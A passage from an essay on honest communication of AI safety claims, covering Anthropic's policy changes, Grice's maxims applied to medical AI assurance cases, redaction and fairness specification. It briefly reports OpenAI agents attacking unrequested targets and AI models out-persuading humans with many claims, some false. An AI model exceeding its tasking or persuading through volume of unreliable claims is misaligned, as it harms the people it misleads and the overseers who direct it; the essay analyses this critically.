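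Only some of Anthropic's reasons for the February change were new. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would act and that the thresholds would produce agreement about the risks, and its disappointment on both counts was new information. But anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not pause, which is when a promise to pause unilaterally matters most. In the company's favour, it revised the policy before the situation it feared had arisen, although some of its models had already come close to the old thresholds. Anthropic says it will try not to lower the safety goals it now publishes simply because it cannot achieve them. By that standard, the difficulty of the higher safeguards would not have justified the February change without the argument about competitors.

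A consistency norm should let developers change their minds, because otherwise it would reward them for keeping bad policies. But a developer's commitments differ from its beliefs because other people rely on them. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could still easily get the impression of a binding promise. If the company knew readers could get that impression, it should have corrected it sooner.

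The argument about competitors also limits what Anthropic may claim about its models. Suppose other companies' models carry a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe and a new model raises the total to 3.2%. Its developer could argue that release is justified because the model adds only 0.2 percentage points, but could not call the overall risk low. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. Keeping that promise would prevent Anthropic from presenting a model as safe when it has only argued that releasing it is justified.

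Later in 2026 the company's position on slowing down shifted again. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation the company wanted. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Both developments were recent, so they pass the test that the argument about competitors failed.

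On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its competitors. He also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor, but Anthropic will try 14 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Someone can consistently support a rule for everyone without being willing to follow it alone.

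The six-week delay is harder to reconcile with the February argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and a short delay is not a pause. But according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei also considers six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, this delay also helps careless competitors, though less than a long pause would. Anthropic could remove the tension by stating how long it is willing to wait alone, and why. Until it does, outsiders cannot predict when it will slow down, which the original commitment was supposed to let them do.

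## Respect for the audience and how readers can check a case

Respect for the audience means treating readers as people entitled to understand, check and contest a claim. Even if a developer keeps its terms and limits fixed for years, readers may still be unable to tell whether its claims are true. Kaas and Habli draw on the philosopher Paul Grice for their account of good safety communication and concentrate on understanding, while Burr and Leslie draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill and focus on checking and contesting.

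### Grice's rules of conversation

Grice observes in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people who talk to each other usually share some purpose and notice when a remark does nothing to serve it. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute what the shared purpose requires at that point in the conversation. He placed four maxims under this principle, most of them with submaxims.

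| Maxim | Submaxims | Breaches in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires; give no more than that | Leaving out that the test had no failed extubations; adding 400 pages of server logs |
| Quality | Do not say what you believe is false; do not say what you lack adequate evidence for | Denying a known fault; calling an untested tool accurate |
| Relation | Be relevant | Answering a question about errors with the number of hospitals that bought the tool |
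| Manner | Avoid obscurity; avoid ambiguity; be brief; be orderly | Giving patients an AUC-ROC; using "ready" in two senses |

Grice wanted to explain how people communicate more than their words literally mean. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader assumes the teacher is cooperating and concludes that the teacher has nothing good to say about the pupil's philosophy.

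Readers of a safety case assume that what its author tells them is relevant to their needs. If a developer writes that a breathing-tube tool made no serious mistakes with 300 patients, a clinician will assume that those patients included the kind she treats, because otherwise the claim would be of little use to her. If the developer knows they didn't, the claim misleads her even though it is true.

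Kaas and Habli want people to use the maxims both to structure conversations about safety and to grade them afterwards. They put relevance first because it depends on what the listener already knows.

### Conversations about the breathing-tube tool

Kaas and Habli illustrate the proposal with imagined conversations, and they give all of them good marks. Some of the answers deserve lower ones.

A clinician asks the developer which features of a patient the tool uses. The developer replies that it mainly uses ones that fit clinical expectations, such as the level of sedation and the ventilator's mode. This answer is clear, relevant and presumably true, but it omits that these features matter on average across the training data, and not necessarily in a particular decision. Kaas and Habli would leave that out because they think further detail might make the answer less relevant. But the clinician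 has to make particular decisions, and if she thinks the tool judges every patient mainly by sedation, she may trust a prediction that depends on something else. The developer should therefore include this detail.

They also suggest that the developer could have added that the tool does not use age, gender or ethnicity. In their later conversation with a regulator, the tool's inputs include all three. The addition would have been misleading at best, and neither listener could have noticed without hearing the other conversation.

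The regulator asks why the tool has inputs such as ethnicity and whether they will bias it. The developer answers that the team left them in because they were in the training data, and that they probably have a negligible effect because their importance is near zero. The admission is candid and "probably" is a suitable hedge, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an average effect can be near zero even when the effect on a few people is large. If ethnicity changed the tool's estimate of readiness by 30 percentage points for 2% of patients and had no effect on the rest, its average effect would be only 0.6 points. Error rates for each group would have answered the regulator's question better.

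The regulator then asks whether there is any evidence that a tool without these inputs would perform differently. The developer admits that nobody has built one, but says it has "reason to believe" that removing the inputs would not reduce the risk of bias. Kaas and Habli praise this reply as honest. It still falls short on quantity, because the regulator asked for evidence and the developer did not even state its reason. Kaas and Habli know of a good one, which is that other inputs can carry the same information. They think the developer may leave it out because the regulator can ask again. She is able to do so because the developer needs her approval, but a patient reading a leaflet has nobody to ask.

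### "I am confident it will correctly predict"

In the remaining conversation, a patient asks a clinician how she can be sure the tool will be right about when to remove the tube. The clinician replies that such procedures always carry risks and that the machine only assists her and agrees with her clinical judgement. She then says she is "confident it will correctly predict" when the patient is ready.

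If she is sincere, she meets the first submaxim of quality, but she almost certainly lacks the adequate evidence that the second requires. In the test by Jia and colleagues, nearly one "ready" in five was apparently wrong, and no patient had a failed extubation. Kaas and Habli stipulate that the tool is acceptably safe, but that doesn't give her enough evidence, because acceptable safety concerns the rate of mistakes among many patients and she has predicted a correct result for one. Even if the tool were right 98% of the time, she could say only that it would very probably be right about this patient.

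A patient who hears that a doctor is confident will assume that she has good reason to be, so reporting only her own state of mind is a weak defence. Having mentioned risks is also a weak defence, because those were the risks of the procedure. The tool's agreement with her judgement is a poor reason for confidence, since a tool that learned from doctors' decisions may repeat their mistakes.

She could instead have told the patient that when the tool indicates someone is ready, it may be wrong about one time in five, so she would not remove the tube based on the tool alone. Staff would first watch the patient breathe with little or no help from the ventilator. This answer is nearly as short as the original and contains no jargon. It also gives the patient something to check, because a relative at the bedside can ask whether the breathing trial has been done.

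### What is wrong with efficient persuasion

Kaas and Habli say the purpose of these conversations is to persuade the listener of a justified claim, which they assume is true. For the listener, they say, the best exchange is "maximally efficient in persuading" them. This is fairly harmless if the claim is true, since it saves everyone time. But an author can't assume this, because Kaas and Habli themselves argue that any claim about the safety of an AI system could turn out to be false. A developer that follows their advice without noticing that its tool is unsafe will persuade people just as efficiently.

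The maxim of quality offers some protection because it forbids statements without adequate evidence, but it doesn't cover omissions. The maxims of quantity and relation do, though what they require depends on the purpose of the conversation. If the purpose is to persuade the clinician, she doesn't need to hear about the missing failed extubations, which may be the most relevant fact in the case if the purpose is to help her decide whether to rely on the tool. The maxims are therefore sound, but Kaas and Habli have combined them with the wrong purpose.

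Kaas and Habli's proposal also needs a norm that authors should not lead readers to believe what is false or what the evidence doesn't support. To follow it, authors should present a case so that readers are much more likely to accept it if its claim is true than if it is false. The norm fits Kaas and Habli's view that knowledge has to come from a reliable process.

Suppose a polished presentation persuades 90% of clinicians that a tool is safe if it is, and 85% if it isn't. A plainer one that includes the weak points persuades 80% if the tool is safe and 20% if it isn't. Anyone who assumes the tool is safe will prefer the polished version. But a clinician's acceptance of that version is very weak evidence of safety, because it multiplies the odds that the tool is safe by only 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Acceptance of the plainer version multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Starting from even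 odds, a clinician's acceptance raises the probability of safety to 51% with the polished version and 80% with the plainer one.

### Persuasion without accuracy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how far persuasiveness can diverge from accuracy. The researchers ran nearly 19,000 text conversations, most about British policy, in which an AI model or a person tried to change someone's mind. The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had been paid to prepare. Coaching did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

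The models seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The people they talked to could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims people heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

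The participants were survey volunteers discussing politics, and an engineer who reviews a safety case has more time and expertise. But many patients and politicians who read a summary are in much the same position as the volunteers. The effect of the models' arguments also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 five to ten months later, but a minister might approve a system in the week she reads about it, before the effect has faded.

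A developer can't show that it has respected its readers by reporting that they were convinced, or even that they felt well informed. A model instructed to write a persuasive safety summary might produce both reactions with a mass of claims, some of them false. That summary would violate Grice's maxims of quantity and quality.

### Letting readers ask and object

O'Neill's Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust* (2002), give a different idea of what an author owes readers. She argued that for a society in which people can trust each other, we need ways to "actively check one another's claims". She meant well-placed trust, which people give to those who deserve it and withhold from others. A campaign that made patients trust every medical AI tool, deserving or not, would fail by this standard.

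Burr and Leslie apply her idea to assurance cases under the name "active enquiry". They regard a case as a living document and the basis for a continuing conversation, because new evidence may defeat its argument and stakeholders may reasonably dispute its goal. They don't want a project team to present the argument as fact to people who can't question it. Burr and colleagues similarly want people to be able to query the evidence and judge its strength.

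Kaas and Habli also say that communication about safety should be continuous. But in their examples, the listener asks, the expert answers, and the case doesn't change. Active enquiry requires that questions can change the case. For example, if a nurse doubts that staff always carry out the breathing trial, the developer should add her doubt to the case as a defeater and answer it there. For this to work, someone has to receive questions, answer them by a deadline and have the authority to amend the case.

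Most readers will never check a case, and O'Neill admits that active checking is hard for many people. Burr and Leslie mention intellectual property rights and a lack of technical knowledge as obstacles. Expecting a frightened patient to audit a neural network would not show respect for that patient.

A patient can benefit from other people's checks. Suppose a case contains a flaw that any careful reader would find, and each of 60 independent readers has a 5% chance of reading the case carefully. The probability that at least one of them finds the flaw is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The patient can rely on these readers if she can find out who they were and what they concluded. She still needs someone to answer her own questions, because the other readers may not share her illness or priorities.

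### Hiding a fact among documents

The 95% probability that at least one reader finds the flaw depends on the length of the case. If the developer adds so much material that each reader's chance of finding the flaw drops to 0.5%, the probability that anyone finds it falls to about 26%, even though the developer has withheld nothing.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which Burr and Leslie cite, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warned that organisations can use transparency to conceal information, as when a company hands over a huge amount of evidence just before a trial. Even when an organisation isn't trying to hide anything, publishing everything leaves readers to find the information, interpret it and decide what matters. Burr and Leslie worried in 2021 that automated reporting would produce floods of documentation and detach developers from their own projects. Length is an even poorer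 sign of care now that developers can use AI models to produce long documents with little effort.

Developers can avoid burying important evidence by keeping all the evidence available and putting first whatever is most likely to change a reader's mind. This rule is safer than Grice's second submaxim of quantity, to give no more information than the purpose requires, which a developer could use as an excuse to cut embarrassing results. In the case for the breathing-tube tool, the missing failed extubations belong on the first page and the server logs in an appendix. A reviewer could test for buried evidence by timing how long a competent reader takes to find the strongest objection.

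### What readers understand

There is little direct evidence on how well people understand GSN diagrams. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had used structured notations such as GSN. Many thought the notations helped them and their colleagues organise information, but four disliked them. One complained that they add unnecessary elements to what should be premises and reasoning. The interviewees work with assurance cases, so we can infer little from their approval about clinicians or patients, and people can like a diagram without understanding it.

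Experiments on other kinds of diagram have measured how well people understand them. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) found that people understood graphical and written notes about risk equally well, but took 23% less time with the graphical ones. Another study tested 61 professionals on security risk assessments. They did best with tables, and did better with text-labelled diagrams than with diagrams made of icons.

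Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has sentences inside its boxes, so it may be easier to follow than icons. But readers must first learn its symbols, and published definitions of the context symbol allow more than one interpretation. An author would be wise to offer a table or plain prose as well.

Readers also misunderstand statements of uncertainty. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier et al., 2007) describes a training session for 160 gynaecologists. They were told that 1% of women have breast cancer, that mammography detects 90% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9% of women without cancer. Only 21% correctly chose about one in ten as the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. After they learned to think in numbers of people instead of percentages, 87% did. In those terms, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer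 and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the other 990, so 9 of about 98 positive results are correct. A clinician similarly needs to know how many of every 100 "ready" predictions are wrong, which she can't work out from an AUC-ROC of 0.94.

Words can be even vaguer than percentages. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found that lay readers in 24 countries took phrases such as "very likely" in climate change reports to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the writers intended. Adding numerical ranges brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

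The best evidence suggests that authors can admit uncertainty without losing much of their readers' trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving people a numerical range reduced their trust only slightly, and most of the loss occurred when uncertainty was expressed in words. A clinician could probably tell a patient "about one time in five" without losing the patient's trust.

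The developer can also test understanding directly, by asking a few clinicians what the tool gets wrong, how often, and what they would do about it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes something similar for decision-makers who rely on safety cases for the most capable AI systems. Their understanding would be written down for others to assess, including any simplifications that are useful but strictly false. In the paper's RobotCorp study, the researchers showed that they could assess understanding in this form. It is harder to tell whether the decision-makers have absorbed what is written.

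### Justified secrets

Readers can't check evidence they aren't allowed to see, but authors sometimes have good reasons to withhold it. They may need to protect the privacy of patients whose records the developer used, or to keep back instructions for an attack, which are as dangerous in a safety case as anywhere else. Trade secrecy mainly protects the developer. It may justify hiding the design of a neural network, but not its error rate, because people who bear a risk can reasonably demand to know its size, even if disclosure reduces a company's profits.

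In Grice's theory of conversation, a speaker can quietly violate a maxim, which is likely to mislead the listener, or openly opt out of it, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". An author who deletes a paragraph without a trace commits a quiet violation, because readers will assume that the case is complete. Marking the redaction is a way of opting out. The mark should give the general subject of the missing material, the reason for removing it, whether it supports or weakens the claim, and who outside the company has seen it. If a precise label would reveal the withheld information, the author can use a broader one.

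An author can write versions with different levels of detail, as the ICO suggests, to give each group of readers as much as is safe. Suppose only three patients in the trial of the breathing-tube tool had a rare muscle disease, and publishing their results might identify them. The developer can leave the results out of the public version, but must still warn that the trial can't show how well the tool works for such patients. A reader with the disease needs this warning much more than the figures, because even if the tool made no mistakes with these three patients, an error rate as high as 63% would be consistent with the results at the usual 95% confidence level.

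Someone outside the company should see the full version of a redacted safety case and judge whether the missing material would change the conclusion. Reviewers can often publish an unfavorable verdict without revealing the redacted material. The public version should claim no more than the published evidence and the reviewers' verdict together support. If no outsider has seen the redacted evidence, the author should tell readers that this part of the argument rests on the company's word.

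### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent example is a hard test of these rules. PBS News reports in *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They are not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of their discoveries.

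The statement is a short announcement, not an assurance case, but it makes a safety claim and withholds the evidence. The companies have a strong reason to keep the methods secret, because attackers could use them before people have replaced the vulnerable cryptography. They also listed what they would not publish and advised readers to move to the new standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

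Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication did little harm. Even so, outsiders could check one result much more easily than the other. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtle improvement in speed. A computer can help check a formal proof of it, but human experts often have to confirm that the theorem is the right one to prove.

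In December, readers had to rely on the companies and the US government, which the companies had consulted about what to disclose and when. The government is not an ideal outside reader, because the NSA's job includes breaking codes as well as protecting them. People in other countries have particular reason to want a different reviewer. The companies also write that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", which nobody can check without the dates. They don't explain why they withheld the dates, though there may be a good reason, since the dates might help a rival work out which models can make such discoveries.

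Vague warnings also do harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies spoke. People who learn that something is wrong, but not what, tend to guess.

If an attack is practical, the companies could prove that it exists without revealing how it works by breaking a test key that outsiders have chosen. This would not show that the public faces no immediate threat, which is the claim most readers care about. To support that claim, the companies could let a few cryptographers from several countries examine the findings in confidence and publish only whether they agree. Even a simple "we disagree" would not give an attacker much help. The companies could also promise to release the methods once critical systems have moved to the new standards. The joint statement includes neither a review of this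 kind nor a promise to release the methods.

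## From a general norm to the claims of a particular case

Two developers can agree that they should respect their readers and still disagree about what to tell them. One might print the error rate of its breathing-tube tool in the leaflet for patients. The other might leave the number out because many patients misread percentages, and pay a nurse to answer questions by phone. Both are trying to follow the norm, but the norm alone isn't enough to determine which of them has done better.

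Burr and Leslie argue that general principles leave much open because they are pro tanto reasons, which count in favour of an action but can be outweighed by other reasons. Respect for readers, for example, is a reason to publish the details of a security flaw, but the danger of an attack may outweigh it. An outweighed reason still has some force, so a developer that withholds evidence should at least tell readers it has done so.

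Principles also need to be specified, or turned into definite requirements for a particular context. Burr and Leslie compare a chatbot that teaches children with one that helps to assess people with mental health disorders. The developers of both should respect their users' autonomy. For the teaching chatbot, this might mean letting a child attempt a problem before giving the answer. For the assessment chatbot, it might mean letting people know who will read their assessment.

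Reasonable people often specify the same principle differently. In *Fair by design*, Kaas and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Other researchers replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides opposed racial discrimination, but ProPublica looked at error rates and the researchers looked at the reliability of a prediction. The same two measures conflicted for the breathing-tube tool. The company behind COMPAS denied that its predictions were biased but has not published its reasons for preferring one measure to another.

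A precise specification can still be a bad one. Kaas and colleagues imagine a hiring model that discriminates against women, and a developer who adds a rule that selects one woman for every man. The rule equalizes the number of women and men selected, but the model assesses women as badly as before.

### Reflective equilibrium

Burr and Leslie use reflective equilibrium, a method they take from John Rawls, to get from a principle to a specification. People start with a principle and their judgements about particular cases, look for conflicts between them, and revise whichever seems less secure until the principle and the judgements fit together.

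Suppose a hospital tool flags patients who are likely to deteriorate. The team starts with the principle that the tool should treat everyone alike, and sets one cut-off for all patients. It then finds that the tool flags 90% of deteriorating patients who have full medical records, but only 70% of those with patchy records, many of whom live in poor districts. The team thinks this is unfair, so it adopts a new principle that equally ill patients should have an equal chance of being flagged. But the team could satisfy that principle by lowering the higher rate to 70%, which would help nobody, so it revises the principle again, aiming to raise the lower rate without reducing the higher one.

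The final principle is clearly better than the original. However, the method guarantees only that a team's beliefs fit together. People who share a prejudice can comfortably agree, and two careful teams may reach different principles. Burr and Leslie accept that the result is always open to revision. They also require a fair procedure, so the quality of the result depends partly on who takes part.

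### From fairness to a claim about triage

Burr and Leslie work through the example of a hypothetical tool of this kind. It sorts incoming patients by risk of deterioration and advises the clinician. The team starts from the principle of fairness, because the tool could be less accurate for some groups and leave them in worse health.

The team soon decides that greater health equity isn't enough. Good care also requires patients' informed consent, so clinicians and patients need some explanation of the tool's advice. The team must now decide whether to treat fairness or explainability as a means to the other, treat them as equal goals, or write a separate case for each. Burr and Leslie treat explainability as a means to fairness, only to keep the example simple. The choice matters because a tool might then pass even if no patient could understand its advice, as long as all patients were equally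 confused.

The first draft of the top-level claim is that use of the tool "helps advance health equity". Burr and Leslie improve it by specifying that healthcare professionals use the tool in a formal healthcare setting, and by adding a description of the tool and a definition of health equity. The team could use the World Health Organization's definition, which Burr and colleagues quote: the absence of "unfair, avoidable, and remediable differences" in health between groups, though someone still has to judge which differences are unfair. The new draft also replaces "helps" with "can help", which is much easier to show because a tool that could advance equity but never does would satisfy it.

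Several claims about the project and the system must then together support the top-level claim. One danger is diagnostic access bias, where some people have less access to tests, perhaps because they live far from a hospital, so the data misrepresent how common a disease is among them. The team consults clinical experts and social care workers, and claims that it has "minimised" the effect of bias before building the model. This claim involves an unstated value judgement, because the team could nearly always have looked harder and had to decide when to stop. Choosing whom to consult involved another value judgement, and the team included no patients, who might know why their neighbours avoid the clinic.

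For evidence, the team might cite an equality impact assessment, a study of how a project could affect different groups. Burr and Leslie use one assessment to support two claims. But the team in their example wrote it at the start of the project, so it can show what the team planned but not how the finished tool performs. Burr and Leslie also observe that readers who trust the team may accept a claim without any documents, so an author has to decide how much evidence to give readers who don't require it.

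The warrant comes last. Suppose the team trains the model with a fairness constraint, a rule that limits how far its results may differ between groups, and has evidence that the model obeys it. To conclude that the tool is fair, the team also needs a reason to think the constraint was the right one. Burr and Leslie's warrant is that a representative group chose it after deliberation. This supports the choice of constraint, but not the team's earlier choices about how to relate the two goals, which differences are unfair and when to stop looking for bias. A careful author would write a warrant for each of those choices or admit that the team decided alone.

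### A heart-imaging tool

Burr and colleagues tried the method on CemrgApp, a platform for analysing heart scans. Their case covers one part of it, a tool that measures scar tissue in the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers. Scarring there plays a role in abnormal heart rhythms. A neural network outlines the chamber, and the software then builds a 3D model and colours it by the amount of scar. Researchers use the tool, but no clinic relies on it for diagnosis.

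The team specified fairness as reducing bias, including diverse people, having an equitable impact, and not discriminating. It wrote six claims under these four headings.

| Claim | Support so far | What the team still needs |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces variation between operators, and with it the effect of their biases | A reproducibility study | New checks as the software changes |
| Its images help patients take part in decisions | None | Surveys, focus groups or similar tests |
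| Its interface is intuitive | A protocol written with clinicians | Feedback from a representative sample of users |
| It is open-source and easy to obtain | Public code and a free licence | Nothing further identified |
| It needs little computing power | None | A metric |
| It does not discriminate between patient groups, and works consistently for users with different training | Input data in which 42% of patients were women | Tests on other groups, such as elderly people |

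The most fully supported claim, that the tool is free to obtain, is only loosely connected to fairness. The tool works only on a specialised type of MRI scan, so free software does little for a hospital that can't afford the scanner. The reproducibility study has a similar limitation, because the tool's results would be perfectly reproducible even if it underestimated scarring in women by the same amount every time.

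The figure of 42% describes the patients in the data, not the accuracy of the results. Burr and colleagues illustrate the difference elsewhere in their report with a diagnostic tool that is right about all 98 patients from one group and wrong about both patients from another. The tool is 98% accurate overall and 0% accurate for the second group. Including more patients from that group would make the problem easier to detect, but somebody would still have to measure accuracy for each group separately.

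The team describes these gaps openly, and its diagram shows six claims with only three items of evidence. The exercise also helped people who had never written an assurance case to think about fairness. This benefits the developers, but it gives readers no reason to believe the top-level claim that the design and development of the tool ensure fair and equitable use and impact.

### Patterns from above and below

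A team that has worked this out for one tool can save the next team some effort by turning its case into an argument pattern, or reusable template. Patterns can be top-down, where the designer starts from principles and fixes the structure, or bottom-up, where the pattern comes from existing cases or from the people a system affects.

Burr and Leslie think that ethical patterns will have more legitimacy if they develop from the bottom up. If several cases about protecting human dignity in criminal justice converged on one structure, they would take this as a sign of its reliability. But convergence can also come from habit. In another example from Burr and colleagues, researchers built a tool to predict high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. They chose its models because other researchers commonly used them for similar problems, and its performance measures because they were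 the defaults in a software package. Burr and colleagues point out that such choices need a justification. If a pattern were drawn from many projects like this one, the software's default measures would become part of the norm.

Consulting affected people avoids that problem, but it takes time, and each new group has to start again. A top-down pattern is quicker to use and easier to compare across systems, though its designer may overlook something that matters to the people at risk. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) combine the two approaches in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. They supply a detailed template and want affected people to help fill it in and, if necessary, to change it.

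Porter and colleagues base their template on "4+1" principles. Four come from medical ethics: do good (beneficence), do no unjustified harm (non-maleficence), respect human autonomy, and distribute benefits and burdens justly. The fifth, transparency, supports the others by giving people the information they need to check each claim. The top-level claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, which they define, in Scanlon's terms, as meaning that no affected person could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

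To fill in the template, the author makes three tables, showing who benefits from the system, who bears its risks and whose autonomy it limits. For the argument about justice, the author then uses all three to look for unfair combinations, such as a group that bears a risk but gets no benefit, and to ask whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, a mixed team, including affected people or their representatives, uses reflective equilibrium to decide whether the distribution is acceptable and what to change if it isn't.

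Porter and colleagues apply this test to an imaginary robo-taxi service. Passengers gain convenience, but human taxi drivers may lose their jobs. If the drivers receive neither a benefit nor meaningful compensation, the service fails the test however many passengers gain, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis could approve it because it adds up gains and losses across everyone. The participants might therefore make their agreement conditional on retraining for the drivers.

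The template lists the questions participants should ask and leaves most of the answers to them. This is sensible, but it means they must make a large value judgement about whom to count. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case should cover the people who mine the minerals for the hardware, the workers who label training images, and future generations. Leaving these groups out keeps the case manageable, but Porter and colleagues warn that it could become "wilful myopia".

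### An ethics case for a voice agent

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) tested the template on Dora, an AI voice agent that phones patients after routine treatment such as cataract surgery and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it. The evidence on its accuracy was fairly good. When researchers compared its recommendations with those of an eye specialist who hadn't seen them, Dora flagged about 94% of the patients the specialist flagged (its sensitivity) and cleared about 86% of those the specialist cleared (its specificity).

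The team held four workshops and identified frontline clinicians as a group that a safety case focused on patients could easily have missed. Clinicians might benefit from Dora because it takes over repetitive calls, but they might also burn out faster if they see only the difficult cases. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, and individual clinicians have little say but may take the blame for its mistakes. The workshops also produced suggestions, such as offering patients a call from a human instead and clarifying who is responsible for errors.

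The case has serious gaps, which Kaas and colleagues acknowledge by calling the results interim. They applied the template themselves, and three of them worked for Ufonia, Dora's developer. They thank two other people for early involvement in the workshops. They planned to bring in patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later, so their most important finding concerned people whose representatives had not yet had a chance to discuss it.

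The template also forbids "undue" limits on autonomy, but nobody had defined "undue". The team found no clearly unfair combination of benefits and burdens, but they assumed that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not undue, which was one of the main things the case had to establish. For example, they noted that patients consent implicitly by accepting the call and staying on the line. Whether that is enough consent from a 76-year-old (the average age in one study of Dora's users) depends on what respect for autonomy requires, which the template doesn't specify.

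The benefits and burdens also have no common scale. Patients who can't use Dora, such as those who don't speak English, may still gain if it shortens the queue for everyone. The team reports that the average wait for a cataract follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four. Even if the hospital meets the target, someone has to judge whether a shorter wait makes up for exclusion from the service.

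### Vague norms, missing evidence and careless authors

The gaps in these two cases have different causes, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes the norm is too vague, as with "undue" limits on clinicians' autonomy. More data would not help, because the Dora team could survey every clinician in all twelve trusts and still not know how much say clinicians ought to have. Instead, people with a right to take part in the decision need to make the norm more specific. They might agree, for instance, that any clinician may remove a patient from Dora's list before the call without giving a reason. A reviewer could check whether a hospital follows that rule.

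Elsewhere the norm is clear enough but the evidence is missing. Everyone would agree that the heart-imaging tool shouldn't be much less accurate for elderly patients, but nobody has tested it. The remedy is to run the test or, until then, to make a narrower claim. Testing can be expensive, and Burr and colleagues mention both the cost of obtaining data and the difficulty of sharing it between research organisations.

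An author can also break a clear norm. The heart-imaging case includes the claim that the tool "does not discriminate across different patient groups", although the team knows that it hasn't tested most of them. Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence already covers this. The author can correct the claim without a workshop or trial, by writing that 42% of the patients in the input data were women and that the team has not yet tested accuracy for other groups, such as elderly people. The fault is minor in an openly unfinished example, but it would be serious in a published case, where a reviewer should insist on the correction.

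The team has neither a metric nor evidence for its claim that the tool needs little computing power. Before it can collect the evidence, it has to decide what counts as little, perhaps little enough for an ordinary hospital computer to process a scan within half an hour.

The reason a developer gives for missing evidence matters. Fairness is a complex idea with many definitions, but that doesn't excuse a company for not testing its tool on elderly patients, because nearly any definition would require the test.

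### Whether a partial case is worse than none

If most cases fall short of the norms, publishing one might do more harm than publishing nothing. Readers may trust weak claims because a numbered diagram makes them look rigorous.

The way claims combine makes this worse. Suppose a top-level claim needs six others to be true, and a reader can be 95% sure of five of them but only 50% sure of the sixth. On this argument, the top-level claim can't be more than 50% probable, even though the case looks nearly complete. If the six claims are independent, the probability is 0.95⁵ × 0.5, or about 39%.

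Meeting one norm can increase the harm from breaking another. If a summary doesn't mention that nobody has tested the tool on elderly patients, a clear version will mislead more people than an obscure one, because more people will read it. Economists call a general form of this problem the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. When one condition for an ideal outcome fails, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily bring the outcome closer to the ideal.

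This is a good argument that authors should disclose the gaps before they polish the prose. GSN helps a little because it has a symbol, a small diamond, for a claim that the author has not yet developed. A partial case that marks its gaps this way is unlikely to mislead a careful reader.

The argument is weaker as a reason to publish nothing. Developers without an assurance case still make claims about their products, often in slogans such as "committed to fairness" that nobody can test. The figure of 42% is poor evidence that a tool doesn't discriminate, but a critic can at least ask how accurate the tool is for women or for patients over 80.

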